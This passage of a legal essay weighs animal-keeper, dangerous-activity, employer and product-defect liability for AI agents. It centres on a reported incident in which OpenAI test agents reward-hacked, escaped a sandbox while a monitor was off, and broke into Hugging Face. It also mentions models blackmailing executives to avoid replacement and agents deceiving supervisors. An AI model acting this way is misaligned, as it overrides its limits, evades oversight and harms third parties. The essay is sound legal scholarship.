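Kate Darling, who studies human-robot interaction at MIT, brought the comparison to a wider public in *The New Breed* (2022). She uses animals mainly to argue against blaming the machine. In an interview with WIRED, she recalled that medieval courts tried pigs for attacking children and summoned rats and locusts for destroying crops, sometimes with defence lawyers. She sees a similar mistake in proposals to hold a robot accountable because no human could have anticipated the harm. Courts stopped trying animals because animals cannot bear human responsibility, and InsideHook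 reports that she thinks the same of robots. This is a good reason not to sue the machine, but it doesn't show that a keeper who isn't at fault should pay. Darling herself warns that robots differ from animals in one important way, because corporations create them.

Commentators on the incidents of 2026 have often compared AI to more dangerous animals. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University who also advises an insurer, gave Douglas the example of a tiger in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*. If the tiger gets out and bites someone, its owner must pay, no matter what precautions they took. Lior favours strict liability for AI because it is so hard to establish what anyone could have foreseen or what caused the harm, and she admits that the view is unpopular. She thinks the law will move to negligence once AI has enough safety mechanisms, equivalent to seat belts and airbags in cars.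 Similarly, the law stops classing an animal as wild once people have generally domesticated its kind.

In August 2026, The Economist's *Should AI labs be treated like the owners of dangerous animals?* argued that developers should be responsible for what their models do. It reported a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil that resembles the rules on wild animals. By then Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had disclosed behaviour like that of OpenAI's models during tests. The Future of Life Institute has suggested sorting systems by risk. It contrasts a pet wolf that kills a neighbour's chickens with a Chihuahua that does the same, and proposes that particularly risky AI, such as autonomous weapons, might be treated like the wolf.

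*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post written soon after OpenAI came forward, would make whoever deploys a model liable for its actions as if the deployer had taken them, in both criminal and civil law. The post likens an AI more to an employee than to a dog. A commenter pointed out that farmers already pay for the damage their animals do, regardless of intent. Another commenter accepts that a dog's owner should pay for the victim's stitches, but calls it "frankly deranged" to treat the owner as having bitten the victim. That objection seems right, and it limits what the animal comparison can support, because the rules on keepers move a loss from the victim to the keeper without treating the animal's act as the keeper's own.

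Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, comes closest to proposing a statute, and would adapt the Animals Act 1971 to make an AI agent's user its keeper. A "dangerous species" might include an agent with known criminal features, one without safeguards, or an openly released model that had not gone through proper safety testing. Under the Act, keepers of a dangerous species are liable whether or not they knew of the danger. Krook sees a gap in the scheme because a user whose agent had never behaved dangerously would not know of the danger and so would not be liable, but this gap would exist only for agents that the new law did not class as a dangerous species.

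### A tiger, an untested dog or a known biter

The animal rules do not cover software, so a court or legislature would have to extend them. If one did, the result for the Hugging Face breach would depend on which animal it compared the AI to.

The case for treating the prototype as a tiger is fairly good. OpenAI never planned to release it, so the public had no experience of living with it. OpenAI was testing how well it could break into computers, ran it without some of the usual safeguards, and relied on a sandbox much as a zoo relies on a cage. Like a tiger's keeper, OpenAI would then have to pay even if its sandbox had been the best in the industry, so nobody would need to argue about the alert in June or the monitoring software that was not running.

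However, the law classifies animals by species, so a tiger counts as dangerous even on a lead. OpenAI's later test showed that the same model could be far less dangerous when it ran in the public ChatGPT setup. A rule based only on the model would have to classify it as dangerous in both setups or in neither. Classifying the whole setup, including the tools, permissions and safeguards, would make more sense, but the law would then no longer be treating AI systems as it treats animals.

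OpenAI could reply that a new model is more like a dog with no history. If a court agreed, Hugging Face would have to prove negligence, unless it could show that OpenAI knew how such models tend to behave. In England, *Welsh v Stokes* would help Hugging Face, because the court accepted that knowing how horses in general behave was enough, and an AI company knows at least as much about reward hacking. A small firm that rented the same model might know nothing about reward hacking and escape liability, like the novice horse owner in Lord Scott's dissent.

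There is also evidence that OpenAI had some warning, since its staff had caught agents reaching the internet weeks before the attack. The news failed to reach the right leaders, but that would probably not help OpenAI much, because under the Animals Act the knowledge of an employee in charge of the animal counts. OpenAI would do better to argue that it knew only of a different tendency. Someone who knows that their dog jumps fences does not necessarily know that it bites, and getting past a network restriction may be closer to jumping a fence than to attacking another company.

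In Germany, OpenAI might claim the exception for domestic animals that serve a business. But it would have to prove that it supervised the agents properly, and the events of June and July would make that difficult.

Hugging Face might not recover its losses even if the law treated the prototype like a tiger. The strict liability rules in the Restatement cover injury to people and damage to tangible property, but Hugging Face spent money on staff time and forensic specialists and lost the secrecy of some data. Commenters on the forum post disagreed about whether Hugging Face had suffered enough harm to sue, and one thought it could at least claim the cost of cleaning up. A legislature that copied the tiger rule word for word could easily leave such costs out, so it would have to state that digital losses count.

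### Instinct as an excuse

Calling the behaviour an instinct can also help the keeper. MacHugh did not have to pay for his ram's attack, because aggression is normal in rams. OpenAI could similarly argue that any capable model trained on scored tasks will look for shortcuts, so the prototype's tendency to do so was not abnormal for its category. The incidents that The Economist reported at other organisations would support this argument, but they would also make it harder for a developer to say that it had no idea what its models might do.

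This excuse is harder to make under English law. Normal behaviour still meets condition (b) if it appears only in particular circumstances, like the aggression of a cow with a calf. Many of the agents at OpenAI had exercises that were impossible to solve, and being scored on an impossible task seems to be such a circumstance.

The reasons for the excuse are long acceptance and shared risk, and the lack of both makes it weaker still here. Nobody has accepted software that breaks into strangers' computers, and Hugging Face was not exposing OpenAI to the same risk in return. For now, the nature of these systems should count against the keeper. It may later count in the keeper's favour for small and familiar faults, such as an email assistant that copies in the wrong colleague.

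### The objection that people design AI systems

In *Why robots should not be treated like animals* (2018), Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio reject the comparison. On liability, they argue that people create robots entirely, whereas a dog's owner only trains an animal that nature supplied. In their view, engineers know everything about a robot's circuits, programmers write its instructions, and even a machine that learns depends on people to set it up and train it. They also repeatedly stress that animals suffer and robots do not, but this bears mainly on how people should treat robots, not on who pays for damage.

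Danaher doubts that the difference is so sharp. Engineers also start from materials and techniques that other people developed, and people have shaped farm animals and pets through many generations of selective breeding. Engineers do not know everything about their machines either, because they work in teams, rely on ready-made parts and use some software that nobody can fully interpret. And knowing how something works does not make a person responsible for what it does. Scientists have mapped the genome and neural circuitry of a small worm, *C. elegans*, but they are not responsible for the worms' behaviour.

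In his reply about control, Danaher cites José Delgado, a Spanish neuroscientist who put electrodes in a bull's brain and used a radio controller to stop it from charging at him. Dog owners could in principle carry a similar device, and Danaher suspects that the law doesn't require one mainly because it would be cruel. How much control the law requires therefore depends partly on whether the thing being controlled has moral status. If AI systems have none, the law can require more control from their keepers than from dog owners. Concern about cruelty does not explain why OpenAI wasn't running the software it had that could monitor its agents' written reasoning and alert staff.

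Part of Johnson and Verdicchio's case no longer fits modern AI, because nobody wrote the behaviour of OpenAI's prototype into its code or fully understood it in advance. But they are right that people make these systems, and this strengthens the claim against a developer. OpenAI's training had reinforced the habits behind the attack, whereas MacHugh had only bought a ram. Johnson and Verdicchio would also hold manufacturers liable, because robots are manufactured products with some degree of unpredictability. Their objection therefore changes the legal basis for payment without giving the manufacturer a defence. Danaher adds that the comparison is still useful against anyone who thinks a machine's independence excuses its maker, since a horse's independence does not excuse its owner.

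A better reason to avoid the word "instinct" is that some AI agents can describe a rule before they break it. Ulpian thought an animal could not commit a wrong because it had no reason, but some of OpenAI's agents wrote about the limits of their task and then exceeded them. A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* objected that an AI is only a malfunctioning machine, and the author replied that nobody asks a tractor to plant seeds and then finds it has broken into a neighbour's tool shed to steal some. In this respect, an employee may be a closer comparison than a tractor or a dog. But this doesn't help the keeper's case, because the keeper can give such a system written instructions as well as confine it.

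### New versions, thousands of copies and no settled norm

A dog that bit someone last year is still the same dog, but developers keep retraining and replacing their models, so a developer could say that the version that misbehaved no longer exists. This argument could defeat a claim based only on one version's history, but it is a poor defence for a company that made both versions and saw what the earlier one did. Similarly, a breeder whose last three litters bit people would struggle to claim ignorance about the fourth. One commenter on the forum post would also apply a penalty to a model's descendants, unless they were shown to be far safer.

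A deployer has a better excuse than the developer for not knowing how a model behaves. If the developer updates a rented model overnight, the deployer is like a keeper whose animal has been swapped for another, and may not know its habits. Frequent updates are therefore a reason to seek payment from the developer rather than leave the loss with the victim.

A keeper's knowledge of the danger is easier to prove for an AI model than for a dog, whose reputation depends on its own behaviour. Exact copies of a model share the same internal numbers, so an attack by one is a warning about the others. The warning is imperfect because behaviour also depends on the setup and the task. At OpenAI, some agents joined the attack while others declined. A commenter on the forum post asked who would build a product on a model that might become illegal because somebody else had done something strange with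 it. A rule that treated every incident as notice to every deployer would also discourage deployers, though less severely. A fairer test would be whether the earlier incident happened in a setup like the deployer's own.

Copying a model also increases the number of possible keepers. Once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, it cannot control or recall the copies. Under the forum post's proposal, whoever runs a copy would be responsible for it, so Google would be responsible for Kimi if it ran the model on its own hardware, and a private person would be responsible for a DeepSeek model running at home. Krook would hold the user responsible. The two answers can be combined, since under the Animals Act an owner and a stable can both be keepers of the same horse.

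The Roman option of handing over the animal would be useless for AI, though, because a company that gave up one copy of a model would lose nothing, unlike a farmer who gave up his mule. Krook similarly points out that a user could replace a punished AI agent by opening a new chat.

The lack of a settled norm is a more serious problem. Section 23 of the Restatement applies only if an animal's dangerous tendency was abnormal for its category. In *McQuaker v Goddard*, experts could tell the court how camels behave all over the world. Nobody has comparable experience of frontier models, the most advanced AI models, or has settled which category they belong to. OpenAI's prototype was extraordinarily aggressive compared with the assistants people use to draft letters, but it may have been ordinary among models that developers set to hacking without the usual safeguards. The choice of comparison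 could decide the case, so section 23 cannot simply be carried over to AI, and the argument from instinct fails to the extent that it relies on that rule.

The rule for wild animals holds up better because it does not compare an individual with the rest of its kind. It still depends on whether people have generally domesticated the kind and whether it is likely to do harm unless restrained. A legislature could make up for the lack of experience with a new kind of system by presuming it wild until its keeper proves otherwise, and Lior's preference for strict liability at this stage comes close to that. But the presumption would apply to a new spelling checker as well as to a hacking model unless someone first decided how dangerous each use was, and the comparison with animals provides no way to measure that.

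## Liability without fault for dangerous activities and for agents

To apply the tiger rule to software, a court would first have to decide which uses of AI are dangerous. Judges have made similar decisions about reservoirs, explosives and chemicals since the nineteenth century. Once they find an activity dangerous enough, the person who runs it pays for the harm even if nobody was careless. An employer can also be liable without being careless, when an employee commits a wrong at work. Someone harmed by an AI system could try either argument without relying on the tiger rule, but neither has been tested much on software. Eastland reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) that American courts have set few precedents on who pays when an AI agent goes rogue.

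### The reservoir and the mine

The English rule on dangerous things comes from *Rylands v Fletcher*. Rylands hired contractors to dig a reservoir for his cotton mill. They found five blocked mineshafts in the bed, but nobody knew that earlier miners had filled them poorly or that they led into Fletcher's mine. Water broke through in 1860 and again in 1861, and Fletcher closed the mine after a warning from the inspector of mines. He sued, and won in the House of Lords in 1868.

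Lord Blackburn, who sat in the court below, wrote the rule that lawyers still quote. A person who, for his own purposes, brings onto his land and keeps there "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" must answer for the damage that naturally follows if it does. Rylands was liable even though he knew nothing about the old workings. Blackburn relied partly on the law about straying cattle, but the judges were probably also thinking of burst dams. The UK Human Rights Blog points out that the Dale Dyke reservoir had burst in 1864 and killed 238 people.

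The House of Lords later narrowed the rule in *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994). Workers at a tannery had spilled small amounts of solvent for years. The solvent seeped into the groundwater and reached a water company's borehole more than a mile away, and the company had to find another supply. The court held that the tannery did not have to pay, because nobody could reasonably have foreseen at the time of the spills that they would pollute the water. Even a careful defendant can be liable under the rule, but only for a foreseeable type of harm. The claimant need not show that anyone could have foreseen how it would happen.

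In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), the House of Lords confined the rule to unusual and exceptionally dangerous uses of land. A council's pipe carrying water to a block of flats did not qualify, even though a leak from it washed away the ground under a gas main. The judges also treated the rule as part of the law that protects land, so it no longer covers personal injuries.

The barrister who wrote about the Hugging Face breach for the UK Human Rights Blog considers how the rule in Rylands v Fletcher would apply if both companies were English. An AI agent that can conspire with others certainly seems likely to do mischief if it escapes. ExploitGym measured how well models could break into computers, so Hugging Face could argue that a break-in was a foreseeable type of harm, even if nobody knew about the flaw that let the agents out. The rule's connection with land is a bigger obstacle. Fletcher's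 mine flooded, whereas Hugging Face received data and commands, and lost staff time and the secrecy of some code.

A court could extend *Rylands* to cover this. The barrister sees a case for doing so, because outsiders often cannot find out what went wrong inside an AI system, let alone prove fault. But the barrister thinks a court is unlikely to do it, since most incidents reported so far could support a negligence claim. Trespass to goods, the tort of directly interfering with someone's property, may fill some of the remaining gaps. In a 2026 case, the High Court held Saudi Arabia liable for this tort after spyware infected a government critic's phones. That intrusion was deliberate, and no court has yet decided whether an unintended intrusion into a database is also trespass.

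### The American test

Most American states impose strict liability for physical harm from "abnormally dangerous" activities, even if nothing escapes from land. Under section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not "of common usage". The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) counts this among the four forms of liability that matter most to insurers of such risks.

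Blasting rock in a town meets both conditions. Driving kills far more people, but almost everyone does it or relies on it, so an injured pedestrian generally has to prove negligence. An activity can also be in common usage when only a few companies carry it on. The Restatement's commentary gives the example of gas and electricity. The wires from a power grid go into nearly every home.

The condition about reasonable care is often harder to meet. In 1990 a federal appeals court considered a railway tank car that had leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, in a yard near Chicago. The court held that the shipper was not strictly liable, because such leaks generally happen when somebody fails to maintain or inspect a car properly, which negligence law can deal with. It applied an older, six-factor version of the test that many states still use. The factors include whether the activity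 suits its location and how valuable it is to the community.

### Testing a hacking model and selling a chatbot

Running hundreds of agents that have some of their safeguards removed and are trying to break into systems is not an activity in common usage. Only a few organisations do it, and the public is no more involved in it than in a munitions test. Hugging Face would therefore have a good argument on the common-usage condition.

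Hugging Face would have more trouble meeting the requirement that the activity be dangerous even with reasonable care. OpenAI's agents got out through an unknown flaw, and even careful engineers miss some of these. As models get better at finding them, a sandbox that was adequate last year may not be adequate now. But OpenAI thinks that its monitoring software, which was not running, would have raised the alarm in time. If a working monitor or a machine with no network connection would have kept the risk low, the test resembles the leaking tank car more than dynamite. Evidence that OpenAI was careless would help Hugging Face in a negligence claim, but it could therefore weaken the argument that no amount of care is enough.

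In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne raises the same issue about AI agents in general, suggesting that if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to outsiders, companies need to consider whether negligence is an adequate framework. But nearly everything people do carries some risk even with reasonable care, and section 20 requires the remaining risk to be highly significant. A court could judge this by how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A test whose agents might reach a hospital's computers would qualify more easily than one whose agents could reach only a games server. The harm must also be physical, as under the tiger rule, so Hugging Face might still recover nothing.

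An ordinary chatbot is a much weaker candidate for liability without fault. An assistant that drafts letters and answers questions about recipes is unlikely to injure anybody if the company selling it takes reasonable care. Such assistants are also in common usage. As with electricity, it makes little difference that only a handful of companies can train the models behind them. American courts have also usually refused to treat the sale of a dangerous product, such as a handgun, as an abnormally dangerous activity, because the harm comes from what happens after the sale. They apply the law of product liability and negligence to the seller instead.

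So the same model could expose its developer to strict liability in one setting and not in another. That makes sense if the aim is to sort activities by danger, and it avoids classing a model as wild wherever it runs. Intermediate cases are harder to sort. An agent that can spend money or change a supplier's records is more dangerous than a chatbot, but it may come into common usage before any court has ruled on it. Eastland reports that Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines are deploying AI agents in more of their operations.

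### Gabriel Weil's proposal

The law professor Gabriel Weil, whose ideas The Economist discussed after the breach, would apply liability without fault much more broadly, treating the training and deployment of advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI to dynamite. A person hit by rubble from a neighbour's blasting can expect compensation however careful the neighbour was. Weil accepts that this would extend the law significantly, because courts have not treated software development in this way, but he thinks it fits the reasons for the rule. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a forum post, he adds that state legislatures could instruct their courts to apply strict liability to particular kinds of AI harm if the courts would not do so on their own.

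His argument that training a frontier model is highly dangerous even in careful hands depends on the belief that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction. Someone who doesn't share that belief is likely to see most training runs as ordinary computing. Common usage is also a difficulty. Very few companies train frontier models, but the public uses the results so widely that a court might compare the companies to electricity suppliers.

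Strict liability would still leave out the harm that worries Weil most. He argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes, which he calls "practically non-compensable" in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). If humanity were extinct, nobody would be left to sue. After a smaller disaster, the courts might have stopped working. If an AI system killed a million people in an otherwise functioning country, the damages would exceed anything the developer or a plausible insurance policy could pay. A developer that goes bankrupt at $50 billion has no financial reason to care whether it causes $50 billion of harm or $50 trillion.

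Weil proposes charging for the catastrophe in advance, through punitive damages. These are added to the sum that compensates the victim, and one of their traditional purposes is to deter conduct that compensation alone would not deter enough. He would add them when an AI system causes a smaller harm that a court can deal with and that is related to a risk too large to insure. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim of the calculation is that people who create and deploy AI systems should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

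Suppose, as a simplified example, that releasing a model with a certain weakness carries a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of a small accident instead. The expected harm from the disaster is $10 million per release, which no court will ever collect. If courts add $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the small accident happens, the developer will pay an extra $10 million per release on average, which equals the expected harm from the disaster. The developer then has a reason to spend up to that amount on removing the weakness.

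The addition would vary between accidents. In his replies to comments on the *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* post, Weil agrees that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings while doing little about the catastrophe. He would therefore give heavy weight to elasticity, meaning how far the larger risk falls when a developer acts to prevent the smaller harm. If a chatbot gives a wrong dose for a cough medicine, fixing the error probably does little to prevent a catastrophe. If an agent deceives its supervisors to finish a task, preventing that deception might also prevent something far worse. The Hugging Face breach looks more like the deceptive agent, so his scheme could produce a large award for a modest loss.

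He would also require developers to carry liability insurance. The required coverage would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the Berkman Klein Center's summary of a talk he gave at Harvard. Insurance would make it more likely that developers could pay the damages a court awarded.

American courts would have to change a good deal to adopt the punitive part of this plan. They normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them without either. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and that a jury may not use them to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not part of the case. An award of $1 billion for an accident that cost $5 million would be 200 times the compensation, and most of it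 would be for a disaster that had not happened. A statute with a published formula would warn developers what they might owe, but it might not satisfy the Court on either point.

The calculation also requires an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is. Weil hopes technical safety researchers can help with this. But informed people's estimates differ by factors of a hundred or more, and in the example above a tenfold error would turn $1 billion into $100 million or $10 billion. Without a better estimate, the figure would depend heavily on which expert the court believed.

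In *The Limits of Liability* (Institute for Law & AI, August 2024), Weil acknowledges that the scheme struggles where smaller warnings are unlikely to precede a catastrophe. He adds that liability would do little if a state took over the leading AI companies, because governments are often immune from lawsuits and officials respond more to political incentives than to financial ones. In a commentary for the same institute that month, he nevertheless rejects the claim that tort law cannot deal with very large harms. He accepts that existing law deters them too little but argues that it can change. The title of his *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) suggests that he still held that view after the incidents of that year.

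The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, also treats frontier developers' work as a dangerous activity but leaves out the advance charge. It calls the work "ultra-hazardous", an older term for "abnormally dangerous". The bill would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes on the grounds that no single victim, deployer or other firm down the supply chain could absorb or insure a loss on that scale. According to the institute's summary, victims could sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering the injury, and developers could not use contracts to shift liability to their customers. The bill's weakness is that strict liability would apply only to catastrophes, and Weil thinks no developer could pay for the largest of them. Hugging Face's repairs would almost certainly fall below the threshold,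 so the company would have to rely on the ordinary claims that the bill leaves in place.

### Treating the AI system as an employee

An employer's liability for an employee's torts is based on their relationship, so a court does not have to decide how dangerous the work is. American lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the superior answer". The employer pays only for torts committed within the scope of employment. A courier's delivery round is within that scope, but if the driver takes the van to the seaside on a day off and hits somebody, the firm generally does not have to pay.

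Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, wants courts to apply this doctrine to AI. She now illustrates strict liability with an escaped tiger, but in 2020 she preferred comparing AI to an employee over every alternative, including products, animals and electronic persons. In her view, all the other comparisons lead to the same conclusion, that the machine cannot pay and the law must place liability on a human who controls it and can. She calls that person the principal and the AI a "judgment-proof" agent, meaning one that could never pay the damages. Borrowing an example from the law professor Jack Balkin, she compares them to the rabbi of Jewish legend who animates a golem, a servant made of clay, and is responsible for what it does.

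Lior's reasons are mainly practical. A victim usually cannot foresee or prevent harm from an AI system. The principal can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the system, and is also the only party that a regulator can influence with the threat of damages. Lior acknowledges that similarity alone cannot settle which comparison is right, because people choose a comparison for the policy it supports. A reader who does not share her preference for strict liability therefore has little reason to accept the comparison with employees.

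Some AI agents are like employees, and unlike animals, in that they can describe the rules they break. The comparison with employees is also useful in practice, because an employer's liability can cover lost data and money if the tort the employee committed covers them. That would help Hugging Face considerably more than the rule for tigers would.

### The missing wrong

An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a wrong. If a courier driving with proper care hits a child who runs out from behind a parked van, the courier is not liable for the child's injuries, so the courier's firm is not liable either. An AI system has no legal duties and cannot commit a tort, so the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce takes the view that vicarious liability does not apply to AI. Lior's term "judgment-proof" tends to hide this difficulty, because it also describes a penniless employee, who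 can still commit a wrong that a court can identify before making the employer pay.

Legislators could drop the requirement. But then a firm whose AI drove the van would pay for the child's injuries even if the AI had driven perfectly, while a firm whose human driver had done the same would pay nothing. Lior might accept that, since she wants strict liability. However, the rule would no longer match the one for employers, so she would need to justify it by some argument other than the resemblance between AI systems and employees.

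A court could keep the requirement by asking whether the act would have been unlawful if a human had done it. That question is easy to answer for the Hugging Face breach, because a person who used other people's credentials to enter a company's computers would plainly have acted unlawfully. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* predicts that the question will become much harder. AI agents may be able to erase their own memory or communicate in artificial languages, and judges would have to imagine a human doing something no human can do. As an alternative, the paper discusses giving AI agents actual legal duties. An agent could then breach a duty even if it owned nothing, and its principal would pay.

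Even with such duties, a court would need a standard for carelessness. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan discusses this as a "baseline problem" for what he calls artificial negligence. Judges can compare a driving system with a careful human driver, but a system that reads ten thousand contracts in an hour has no human equivalent. If they hold it to the standard of a careful human anyway, they may excuse errors that any decent AI would avoid. Comparing it with other AI systems requires knowing what those systems normally do. There is no settled norm for that, which is also a problem for the animal rules.

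### When the employee disobeys

Employers have argued since at least 1862, often without success, that they cannot be liable for something they expressly forbade, and the owner of an AI system might argue the same. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company*, the driver of a horse-drawn bus pulled across the road to block a rival's bus and damaged it. His employer had given its drivers printed cards telling them not to race or obstruct other buses. The company still had to pay, because the driver was doing the job it employed him to do, though in a way it had prohibited.

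English judges distinguish a ban on how employees do their work from a limit on what work they do, though the two can be hard to tell apart. In 1946 the Court of Appeal held that a firm was not liable for the death of a hitchhiker whom its van driver had picked up against orders. Thirty years later, in *Rose v Plenty*, it held a dairy liable when a milkman took a 13-year-old boy on his round, also against orders, and the boy was hurt. Unlike the hitchhiker, the boy was helping with the employee's work, and the majority thought this mattered.

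An employee who pursues a private aim is more likely to be acting outside the scope of the job. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court ruled on the case of an auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons who held a grudge against the company and posted the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. Morrisons had given him the data to pass on to its external auditors. The court held that the company was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a vendetta rather than doing the company's business.

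If a court treated OpenAI's agents as employees, they would resemble the bus driver more than the auditor. OpenAI had told them to solve the exercises, and nearly all of those that attacked Hugging Face were still trying to pass. The barrier against internet access only restricted how they did the task. OpenAI could reply that it wanted an honest measurement, so agents that tried to fool the scorer were defeating its purpose. But an employer would probably still have to pay if a salesman lied to customers to meet his target, even though the lies may ruin the employer's reputation.

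The Law Commission's example, in which models blackmailed fictional executives after learning that the company would replace them, is harder to classify. The blackmail does nothing for the employer and resembles the auditor's vendetta. A court would have to decide whether a model can have a purpose apart from its task, or whether such behaviour is a fault in how it does the task. If it can have a separate purpose, the deployer would escape liability for the behaviour people fear most, which is a strong reason not to copy the scope rule unchanged.

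### The CLAIM Act and other proposals in Congress

A statute could make a company liable for what its AI agents do without requiring proof that the agent broke a duty. Members of the US Congress proposed laws of this sort in October 2026. The Trump administration has preferred to rely on existing law. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks both think existing liability law would work better than new rules. Experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents, according to Stanciuc's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026).

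On 7 October Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) says the bill aims to clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause, and would make it easier for third parties to sue them. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* also reports that people harmed could seek damages from developers. One example of a third party is a company in Hugging Face's position, which has no contract with the developer.

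Trahan, who sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, calls the text a discussion draft in her announcement, which Targeted News Service carried. Members of Congress circulate such drafts for comment before they introduce a bill, so it has no legal force and its terms may change. Developers will want any final version to include a defence for cases in which a user removed the safeguards or ordered the attack, while victims will want it to rule out the defence that the AI acted on its own.

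Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had already introduced a narrower bill. It would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The civil part fits the Hugging Face breach closely and would not need an analogy to reservoirs or employees. The criminal part is harder to defend where nobody intended or knew of the attack, because a conviction would condemn the company for the agent's act. Neither *Rylands* nor the ordinary civil law of employment imposes criminal liability.

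## Treating the behaviour as a product defect

None of these bills would be necessary if an AI system that acts outside its guardrails were treated as a defective product. Suppose a lawnmower has a lever that should stop the blade when the user lets go, but the blade keeps turning and injures the user's foot. The lever was part of the mower and it failed, so the user doesn't have to compare the mower to a tiger or an employee. By the same reasoning, a guardrail is part of an AI system, and a developer whose system acts outside its guardrails has sold a defective product.

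This approach avoids several problems with the others. The victim needn't prove that anyone was careless, and the court doesn't have to decide whether an AI system can commit a wrong. Having forbidden the act isn't much of a defence for the developer, just as having fitted a lever wouldn't be one for the mower's maker. The Belgian legal scholar Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, supports the general idea. He thinks many of his colleagues exaggerate how unusual AI is, and that AI agents largely resemble traditional products, so the law needs adjustments rather than a new system.

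Harm alone does not prove a defect. Herbosch accepts that this holds for AI agents too, since they will always make some mistakes. The victim has to show what was wrong with the system.

### Three kinds of defect

Section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability sets out the three kinds of defect that American law recognises. A product has a manufacturing defect if it "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised". If one lemonade bottle in a million leaves the factory with a hairline crack and explodes in someone's hand, the bottler must pay, however good its inspections were. An AI-driven robot with a faulty sensor would be similar.

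A product has a design defect if the plan itself is dangerous. If every ladder of a certain model has feet that slip on wet tiles, each ladder was built as intended, so comparing it with the plan reveals nothing wrong. Courts have developed two other standards for such defects.

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would reasonably expect. Under the risk-utility test, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Some courts use one test and others use both, but neither test requires perfect safety.

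The third kind is a warning defect. Even if a paint stripper is as safe as it can be made, its maker is liable if a reasonable label about the fumes would have prevented the injury.

### Which defect a forbidden act reveals

When an AI system breaks an explicit rule, the fault looks more like a design defect, as in a slippery ladder, than a manufacturing defect, as in a cracked bottle. It does resemble a manufacturing defect in that the developer intended a system that would never use a stranger's loyalty points, and the system used them. But a cracked bottle differs from the other bottles, while the copies of a model are identical. If one copy of the booking assistant will take a stranger's points in certain circumstances, the others probably will too.

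The design claim against the booking assistant is strong on either test. Customers don't expect a travel assistant to steal, and an obvious safer design would let it pay only from the customer's own account. Such a restriction on the payment system works even if the model doesn't follow a written instruction. Whenever a developer or deployer relied on an instruction but could cheaply have installed a technical restriction, the victim can point to that restriction as a better design. The instruction also helps show that the risk was foreseeable, because whoever wrote it had thought of that risk.

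A victim has a harder task when no rule covered the act. If two firms' pricing agents start to collude, a victim must identify a design that would have prevented it and show that the risk was foreseeable enough to design against. The consumer expectations test gives little guidance on OpenAI's prototype, because no ordinary consumer has used a hacking model with some of its safeguards removed. The risk-utility test is more useful, because OpenAI could have used a scorer that checked whether an agent had obtained the flag honestly, or run the exercises on machines with no route to the internet. OpenAI could fairly reply that the full ChatGPT safeguards were not a reasonable alternative, because they would have defeated the purpose of the exercises.

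Warnings do little to protect outsiders. According to Herbosch, a developer in the United States may avoid liability for an unsafe agent by adequately warning the people who use or supervise it, even if the person it harms never received the warning. A travel firm might read that its assistant sometimes takes unauthorised actions and decide to use it anyway, but the stranger who loses the loyalty points had no part in that decision.

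The legal scholar Mindy Duffourc thinks the traditional defect categories fit products with AI components badly. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior*, 2026), she points out that courts usually look for a defect in a product's fixed condition, but these products behave, and the law has standards of behaviour only for people and companies. She proposes a new category, "risk management defects". The name suggests that a court would examine how well the maker controlled the product's risks. That would suit a model whose behaviour changes with its setup, but it would also bring the court close to judging the maker's conduct.

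### Inadequate training as a manufacturing defect

Herbosch would move some of these cases into the stricter category by treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. His argument depends on what counts as the product. If the product includes the learning algorithm and the training process, the way a developer trains a model is part of its design. If the product is only the finished set of numbers and operations that turns an input into an output, training data resembles an ingredient, like flour in a bakery. A bakery that uses contaminated flour must pay the customers who fall ill, even if it chose its supplier carefully.

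He presents this as a proposal, noting that no established case law treats training data this way and that under current law a harmful output normally raises a question of design. He also thinks the right view of the product may vary by case, depending for instance on whether the developer or the deployer did most of the training.

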